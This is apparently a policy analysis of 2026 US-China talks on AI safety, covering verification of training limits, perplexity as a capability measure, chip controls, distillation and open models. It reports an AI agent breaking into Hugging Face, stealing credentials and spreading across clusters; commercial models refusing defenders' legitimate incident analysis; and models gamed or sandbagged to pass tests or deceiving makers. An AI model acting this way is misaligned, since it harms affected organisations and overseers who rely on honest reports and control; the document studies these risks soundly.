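1. During training, the chips or special devices on the network cables produce "cryptographic commitments". A commitment is a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, like a sealed envelope.
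2. Later, the developer sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both countries have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitments, so that the developer can't substitute a more innocent version.
4. They run the agreed tests.
5. Only the result leaves the building, for example whether the developer broke a rule.

A country could cheat by tampering with the chips, bypassing the monitored cables or doing the forbidden work on other machines. Both countries would therefore have to inspect all the relevant hardware and keep watching it. Some advanced chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on their combined data without seeing each other's. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. Adding new security features to chips would take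 years, and an outsider can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Separate devices are more promising because engineers could attach some of them to existing chips and build them in older, less secretive factories. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Their caution seems right for an agreement between rivals, because a state has far more money and skill for cheating than an ordinary hacker.

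Power meters could help find undeclared work, because a cluster's declared tasks should roughly account for the electricity it uses. But even a 5% error could hide 15,000 chips in the 300,000-chip data centre, enough to finish the example run in a little over six months.

Testing a model is more direct, and companies and public institutes already do it. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, using confidential computing for safety tests. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't easily prove that it lacks one. The developer might submit a weaker model or train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues recommend that testers keep some of their questions secret, but the developer may then worry that the questions are a way to extract its secrets. That is one reason to release only a short result. Testing products already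 on sale is easier, but it reveals nothing about models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. A frontier project employs many people, and any of them might know about a hidden data centre or a skipped test. Baker and colleagues consider a whistleblower programme ready to implement, but do not know how well it would work, since a government could limit the secret to a few loyal people. There is also a legal problem. If Washington offered rewards to staff at a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would call it spying, and Washington would say the same if Beijing offered rewards to American staff. An agreement would have to name a body to which staff could lawfully report, and protect them from their own government afterwards. This would be difficult for either country, and especially for China, where independent outsiders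 have less power to protect someone who speaks up.

These methods work best together. A cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the weakest check largely determines how well the system works. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre. If whistleblowers would independently reveal half of these sites, the chance of detection would rise to 65%.

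Each side also needs a way to respond when it detects a possible violation. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing a partial penalty. That would keep a false alarm, such as one caused by a faulty power meter, from ending the agreement.

### Amodei's proposals to the Security Council

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised verification at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in the United States. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks.

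Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei wanted governments to take three steps. They would first make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally build a global system of alerts. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that he also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing.

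A narrow agreement can still be hard to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Testers could find out whether a public chatbot helps people make a pathogen, but not whether a military laboratory uses a private model for the same purpose. A ban on using AI this way would still be worthwhile, because few governments would regret keeping it and it would give them a reason to test models.

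Washington and Beijing instead started with their incident channel, which they announced later that week without any system of verification. It resembles Amodei's third step on a smaller scale. Starting there is reasonable, since an alert is useful without checks, but the channel's success would be little evidence of whether the two countries could verify a limit.

Michael Kratsios stated the American objection to global governance of AI at the same meeting. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Roytburg observes that a few rich companies could most easily meet demands for extensive testing and verification, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, is one of them. That is a reason to examine who would pay for the checks, though it doesn't make them a bad idea.

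### OpenAI and Anthropic on measuring a limit

Two months later, OpenAI suggested a more direct measure of ability than computing power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. At each point in a passage, a model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its "loss" is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Lower figures mean better prediction, which tends to go with greater general ability.

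Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they help its competitors. He expects a further jump in abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what the new abilities will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 50% on average. He wants developers to adopt "common limits" and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example of such progress would be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

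Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss figures too. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Pachocki's measure ignores. In this later stage of training, a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback.

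Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much progress the measure misses. Among open-weight models with the same underlying ability to predict text, later models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models in general (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the result would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed all of a company's effort into the later stages.

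The two companies' figures are also hard to compare. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its perplexity look lower. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. The companies could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

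Gaming is harder to prevent, because under a limit a company gains by appearing weaker than it is. Making a model predict text worse takes almost no skill, although making it predict better takes a great deal. An inspector who knew how much computing the company had used could at least recognise a suspiciously bad result, so measuring both loss and computing would work better than measuring either alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to computing power alone because much recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently.

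Neither company has shown how a Chinese or American inspector could confirm its figures. Outsiders can download an open-weight model and calculate its perplexity themselves, as Ivanov did. If Beijing and Washington adopted this measure, developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would be easier to check than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Chinese views on inspection

Reciprocity comes first in Chinese statements about AI. Cai Cuihong, who objects to "intrusive audits", accepts comparable tests but not American control of them. China Central Television was blunter in a post before the September talks. According to a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, it demanded that the United States first prove that its rules are "equally effective against its own companies". It also asked whether Washington shouldn't investigate companies such as Anthropic and have third parties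 audit them before asking China to restrict its models.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition. Washington restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal government's framework for these decisions is secret, so Chinese officials can see that Washington restricted some models but not what rule it followed. The demand for proof is therefore still reasonable, though it would be more persuasive if Beijing offered to open Chinese companies to the same audits.

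The argument that secrecy protects the weaker side comes from nuclear arms control. Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that revealing how many nuclear weapons China has, and where, would make it easier for a stronger enemy to destroy them in a first strike. On this view, the same inspections can put the weaker side in more danger than the stronger one. In 2020, Washington wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to the size of China's.

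This argument applies only partly to AI. A full count of China's chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and a map of data centres could help someone planning sabotage. But knowing what a model can do doesn't allow a rival to destroy it. The leading country also has reasons for secrecy, since its models and methods are the most worth stealing. American companies might resist inspectors from the other country at least as strongly as Chinese companies would.

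Chinese diplomats also tend to want some trust before inspections. In 1996, for example, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed on ways to build military confidence along their borders, and a year later they agreed to limit their forces there and allow inspections. Many Western proponents instead see checks as a substitute for trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let both countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another".

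China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its record does not suggest that it refuses all outside checks. In the 1990s negotiations on a nuclear test ban, it worried that countries with better intelligence would use their findings to demand inspections of others, and it wanted a high threshold for approving an inspection. The final text requires 30 votes out of 51. Similar worries would apply to checking AI by satellite and spying, which need no permission and favour whichever country is better at them.

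Some Chinese experts directly support work on verification. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin helped write a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, which Harack and colleagues cite as highlighting the need for verification. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, among the companies that have built or announced a form of confidential computing. Companies want this feature mainly to protect customers' data, but it is also one of the building blocks of a verification system.

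### Is the gap one of principle or of sequence?

The difference seems to be mostly one of sequence. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could do serious harm, which would be hard to carry out without some form of checking. A checking system that released only a result would avoid most of the access that Cai objects to, so a technical solution could address part of what looks like a political objection.

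The two sides still disagree in principle over who may judge whether a limit has been broken. If the neutral data centre reported that a Chinese company had broken one, China would want a say in the response, and the United States would want the same for an American company. Each would also have to trust chips that the other's companies might have designed. Any Chinese government would find it hard to accept a verdict from an American institution, and the Trump administration has been at least as hostile to international supervision of American companies. An American offer of mutual inspection would usefully test Beijing's position, but Washington's own position makes such an offer unlikely for now.

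Building trust first becomes a problem if it takes too long. A limit that the two countries could verify in 2031 would not help with models that appear in 2027, and by 2031 a dangerous training run might need far fewer chips. The two countries could shorten the wait by developing verification tools before they agree on any limit. For example, they could run the same tests on one open-weight model and compare the results, then try to fool a monitoring device built by engineers from both countries. Neither project would require a company to reveal secrets, and both would show each side whether the other is willing to move on to real inspections.

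## Can safety talks be kept apart from chip controls and open models?

American chip controls did not stop the two governments from discussing AI safety in 2026. The two subjects are still hard to separate, because the same officials handle both and because disputes over who may copy or download a powerful model involve both safety and competition. China has also proposed its own AI export controls, which weakens its complaint about American ones.

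### Is it contradictory to talk and restrict?

Sun and Zhang objected in 2024 that Washington was "engaging in dialogue while simultaneously engaging in suppression", and thought this would make trust unlikely. The researchers at Fudan University go further, calling chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of whether each side is sincere about AI talks.

A government can restrict a rival's access to technology and still negotiate with it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it over nuclear weapons. The Chinese argument is more convincing as a claim about motivation, because an official in Beijing will find it hard to defend cooperation with Washington the week after a new sanction.

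The events of 2026 give that claim only limited support. In July, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reported a warning from industry analyst Paul Triolo that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and Xi's visit in September. Both went ahead. But Triolo was warning about large-scale punishment, and by September Washington seems to have made more accusations without imposing the sanctions. Sun and Zhang also did not want China to stay away from talks, which they thought might help show which American worries were really about security.

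### Xiao Qian's request and the November chip rule

In early September 2026, Xiao asked that neither government impose new sanctions just before a round of talks, and gave examples of distrust on both sides. Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database had reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

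Washington does not seem to have answered Xiao directly, but its actions in November amounted to a refusal. On 16 November, as Trump set off for Asia, his administration issued a rule to limit China's use of advanced chips in other countries. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences to buy these chips, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese developers use data centres in such countries to train their models. The rule also loosened some controls by cancelling a global licensing rule from the Biden era and exempting some systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

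The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Six days earlier, Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had promised that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over chip sales and was preparing for a Chinese response. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November and discussed AI. The rule may have made China less willing to agree to anything specific, but no public evidence shows this.

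Xiao's request would be easier to meet for occasional meetings than for regular ones. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, in May, September, November and December. If each government avoided new restrictions for a month before every meeting, it would be avoiding them for a third of the year. A government that wanted to delay a sanction could then propose another meeting. A promise to give a few days' warning would restrict governments less and still spare the other delegation a surprise.

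### Three Western positions on chip controls

Western proponents of talks disagree about what chip controls are for. After the Beijing summit in May, the news site Domino Theory reported that some experts would keep or tighten the controls, while others would loosen them. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for keeping them out of the safety talks.

| Position | Proponents | What they would do with chip controls |
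|---|---|---|
| Keep the subjects apart | MacCarthy and Schonander | Discuss them elsewhere, if at all |
| Protect the American lead | McGuire, Anthropic | Tighten or maintain them while talking about safety |
| Make a trade | Sebastian Mallaby, Council on Foreign Relations | Loosen them in return for a safety pact |

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that people who disagree about chips can still agree on how to test a model. They add that Washington should not use safety talks as another way to limit what Chinese models can do. McGuire also wants to leave export controls out of the talks.

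Keeping them apart is difficult because Bessent threatened the sanctions in July, led the safety talks in September and runs one of the two bodies that wrote the November rule. His Chinese counterpart in the talks, He Lifeng, is in charge of trade. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. A Chinese negotiator would be wasting an opportunity by not raising them with Bessent. The two governments could leave the argument over chip controls to their leaders and have technical experts meet separately, which is roughly what MacCarthy and Schonander propose.

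The issues would also become harder to separate as the talks got more ambitious. Two governments can compare testing methods without mentioning chips, but they could hardly avoid the subject when negotiating a limit on AI training, because counting chips is one of the main ways to check compliance.

McGuire thinks a bigger lead in AI would give the United States room to develop the rules it prefers and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its rivals have fewer chips. Triolo objects that Anthropic does not explain why cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage from its approach.

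Chip controls may also make Chinese models less safe, as several people at Chinese labs argued in Shanghai. Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026) reports that many of these labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on performance. To make up for this, American labs would have to give up some of their lead to work on safety, but they have a reason not to because they also compete with each other.

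Mallaby calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they did not prevent China from building powerful AI. He therefore thinks Washington should be willing to bargain over them. But if the controls have achieved so little, China has less reason to offer concessions for their removal.

Nvidia's H200 chip shows how trading chips for safety promises could go wrong. By May, the United States had reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Later that month, Fudan's researchers wrote that Nvidia had not delivered any. The American conditions gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. Whichever explanation is right, Washington can't get a safety promise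 in exchange for chips that Beijing does not want on those terms. Beijing would probably concede more for a lasting right to buy better chips, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States.

China could also keep the chips after breaking its promise. Rented computing power in a third country would suit a trade better, because the United States could press the owner to cut off access, but the November rule restricts such rentals.

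People who say that chip controls give the United States "leverage" may mean either Mallaby's position or McGuire's. The two are hard to combine, because Mallaby's plan works only if Washington is willing to lift the controls, while McGuire's works only if Washington keeps them.

### The distillation dispute

On 22 July 2026, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model partly by distillation, training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. This accusation led Bessent to threaten sanctions.

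Chinese developers distil American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve an Alibaba model. OpenAI would find it hard to distinguish a project of that size from ordinary use. The researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

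Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Beijing encourages it as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but the documents do not tell companies to use American models. Chinese military researchers have also used American models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This military use makes it harder for Washington to treat distillation as a purely commercial dispute.

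Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The Moonshot case partly supports their view. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, six weeks before the accusation, and withdrew it for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training K3, but it could hardly have built all of K3 from them in six weeks.

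China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and were an example of "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese developers license their models for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid much of what Moonshot is accused of. The ministry could have made more of the fact that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

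In private, Chinese officials were a little more accommodating. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. The two governments could still try to define when distillation becomes theft, perhaps when it involves fake accounts or stolen passwords. Trade officials could do that without involving the safety experts.

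The dispute did not prevent the September talks, and the commerce ministry's angry statement ended by calling for more dialogue on AI. The dispute probably did more harm to the exchange of testing methods. An American company that thinks a Chinese rival has copied its model will be reluctant to explain how it tests that model, even if the explanation would reveal little.

### China's proposed export controls

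On 16 October 2026, less than a month after the two governments announced their standing dialogue, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, as part of a list of 40 that also covered biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Most of the other items would need a licence.

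The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation ended on 15 November, but exporters had to register some transfers from the day the draft appeared.

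Beijing can no longer easily argue that technology restrictions are incompatible with dialogue, since it proposed restrictions of its own a few weeks before the next round of talks was due. Xi's complaint in July about "overstretching the national security concept" also applies to any government that puts AI on a control list. Pakistan's warning to the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" applies to them too, although Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, was almost certainly thinking of American chips.

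Chinese officials can reply that the two sets of controls have different purposes. American officials say openly that they want to keep China behind, whereas China's commerce ministry called its revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Foreigners would also have much more access to Chinese models under the draft than China has to the best chips under American rules. But Reuters had reported in July that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to its models as retaliation, so the ministry's description may be incomplete.

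The draft could even help the talks. Both governments now say some AI systems are too dangerous to export freely, and both give autonomous hacking as a reason. Their experts could compare what each government would control and why, which would serve Bessent's aim of keeping such systems from criminals. They would have to leave out items that either government lists mainly to protect an industry.

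### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it without its developer's knowledge. In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio discussed whether this is safe, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Fu said that Chinese academics and companies saw openness as a way to find and fix safety flaws quickly, and that it suited the Chinese belief that AI should benefit the people. She was more worried that some large companies' models were completely opaque. Bengio feared that bad actors would misuse open technology.

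Fu also conceded that openness has risks, and Bengio conceded that it makes problems easier to find. The account comes from Fu's own institute, but it is believable because it includes her concession as well as his.

Fu's argument is strongest for hidden defects. If a model contains a back door or gives bad medical advice, many outsiders can discover the problem, and honest users will install a corrected version. The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. If outsiders discover that an open model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version, but a terrorist will keep the old one. Finding the flaw quickly therefore helps little unless someone finds it before the release.

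Bengio's later proposal, made by video to the Shanghai conference in July 2026, takes account of this. He said developers should evaluate their models, share those that are not too dangerous and hold back those above a threshold of risk. Fu could accept that without giving up her argument, since it would leave most models open. They would still have to agree on the threshold and who applies it. Chinese rules require checks before a model's release but do not cover changes people make afterwards, so the checks would need to include an attempt to remove the safeguards.

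MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington against using the talks to make China give up open models. China would see this as an attack on its industry, and the Trump administration itself encourages American companies to publish open models. They suggest joint technical work on the unsolved problem of keeping safeguards in place after people download and modify a model. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, wants the two countries to go further and set red lines for the most advanced open models.

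### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which made one of Hugging Face's machines run its code. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To work out what the agent had done, staff needed a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which contained real attack commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days,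 without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

Chinese commentators saw this as proof that China's approach is right. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, quotes an expert who said the incident exposed "structural flaws" in the closed American approach. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries must cooperate. Xiao also uses the case to argue for international cooperation.

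These accounts exaggerate a little. GLM-5.2 analysed the attack, but Hugging Face's staff closed the security holes and removed the intruder. The company could also use the model without help from Z.ai or the Chinese government. That is an advantage of open models, but it is very little evidence of whether the two governments would help each other in an emergency.

Western reactions were more divided. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a business that depends on open models, said all defenders need powerful models without restrictions. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, writing that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the financial analyst Shrenik Kothari argues that American companies should give different customers different levels of access instead of removing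 their safeguards. OpenAI did something like this when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack.

Trusted access would probably have solved Hugging Face's problem if it had been in place earlier. It would probably not help a Chinese hospital or power company, since Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. An open model may be the only strong one available to them, but attackers can use the same model and remove its safeguards. The Hugging Face incident therefore strengthens the case for giving defenders better tools, but it can't show whether open models do more good than harm.

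### Is Chinese support for openness weakening?

Chinese leaders still praise openness, and Xi made open innovation one of his four themes in Shanghai. But the government is becoming more cautious about the country's most capable models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials began closed-door talks in June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to these models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China. The October draft was much milder than the strictest of these options.

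Chinese companies can still publish models. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Loke thinks Beijing might eventually stop open releases of frontier models but would be hard to persuade. Chinese companies have won users around the world by giving their models away, and they would lose some of those users' trust if this suddenly changed.

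Support for open release seems to be weakening for the most capable models, though not for the rest. DeepSeek has set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, and the Chinese government now wants to know what leaves the country. This is closer to Bengio's threshold than to what Fu said in Paris, but the reasons may be different. Bengio would hold back a model because someone could misuse it, while Beijing might also hold one back because it gives China an advantage. A Chinese company gives up little by publishing a model when a better American one is already on sale, but it would have much more to lose by giving its model away if it took the lead.

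## How far does the contrast hold within each side?

The contrast between Chinese arguments about sovereignty and development and Western arguments about catastrophe fits official Chinese texts quite well, but individuals much less well. Leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and the American president opposes global AI rules because he wants to protect his country's lead.

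### Five joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series. Each of its five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement, and Yao, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed all five.

| Meeting | Main danger | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Terrorists building weapons with AI; AI escaping human control | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, fast shutdown |
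| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Five red lines, backed by access to world markets |
| Venice, September 2024 | The same, from AI that surpasses people | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers | Testing before and after release, red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Legally required testing, delayed release, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

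*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, contains the Ditchley statement. Its 19 signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Four of them worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

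The Beijing signatories went further. Under the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself unless a person approves and helps
- try to gain undue power
- give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things

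The signatories wanted to enforce these limits by making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its rules met a global standard. Cai Cuihong, by contrast, objects to intrusive audits, and Beijing's principle is that each country may regulate AI to suit its own conditions. Yet the signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; and the head of research at ByteDance.

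The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), from FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose project hosted the meeting, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI does not name them, and as an organiser it has a reason to describe the meeting favourably.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, asked governments to treat safety as a field for cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Fu signed it too, though five months later she listed geopolitical interference among her three main concerns about AI. She may think that scientists can separate safety from geopolitics even if governments can't.

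The Shanghai signatories described part of the danger as current, writing that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had placed most of the risk in the future, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted the change. The signatories included a director at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that helps write China's AI standards.

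The scientists' statement from the London meeting moved the emphasis to misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in both languages. The scientists expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and thought delays mattered most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release. They mentioned loss of control only as a later danger. A month after the meeting, Bessent made preventing misuse by non-state actors the aim of the planned government talks. The scientists may have influenced him, but new models such as Mythos could have led him and the scientists to the same subject.

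### How much do the signatures show?

The signatures show that some prominent Chinese scientists accept most of the Western catastrophe argument, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. They also accept remedies stricter than either government has proposed. But the organisers invited people likely to be interested in extreme risks, so the statements can't show how common these views are among Chinese scientists.

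The joint statements are also a poor guide to what the Chinese signatories would have written alone. They hardly mention equal standing or sovereignty, and they give development only a few phrases, such as the Beijing signatories' hope that everyone would share AI's benefits. The scientists may care less about these themes than officials do, or they may have seen no need to raise them at a meeting about safety.

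Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests that the real divide, in both East and West, is between the scientists who founded the field and the people now expanding it for power or profit. This explains why Yao and Bengio agree so easily. But the signatories also include a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, so some of the people expanding AI share the founders' fears.

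### What do Chinese scientists want to do about the risk?

Chinese scientists who worry about advanced AI do not agree on a remedy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three of them, finds that Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. He hoped then that people would merge with a less narrow-minded "superbrain". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later he said that people who fear a sharp spear should build a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. BAAI itself, however, has not produced much safety research.

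Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45-degree law" under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, following a 45-degree line when one is graphed against the other. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for the two. His laboratory has nevertheless done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two of his researchers among the signatories and not him. Although Huang signed the Beijing statement, Zhou's laboratory has done more of the work it called for.

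Zeng Yi signed the first three statements. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue that clear red lines are needed to prevent AI from threatening human existence. But in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng calls preventing risk the "passive" approach and improving the relationship between humans and AI the "active" one. He has also warned that a superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants, and that it would have little reason to be kind if humans were unkind to other forms of life. Zeng looks for much of the solution in human behaviour, while most Western alignment researchers would look for it in the AI system itself.

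Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still quite unintelligent. He was talking about unreliable neural networks, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

Yao, a Chinese scientist, warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and also wants China to gain from managing it. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he explains why an AI more intelligent than people might be hard to control, then recommends Shanghai as a world centre for safety governance.

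### Chinese security analysts and sceptics

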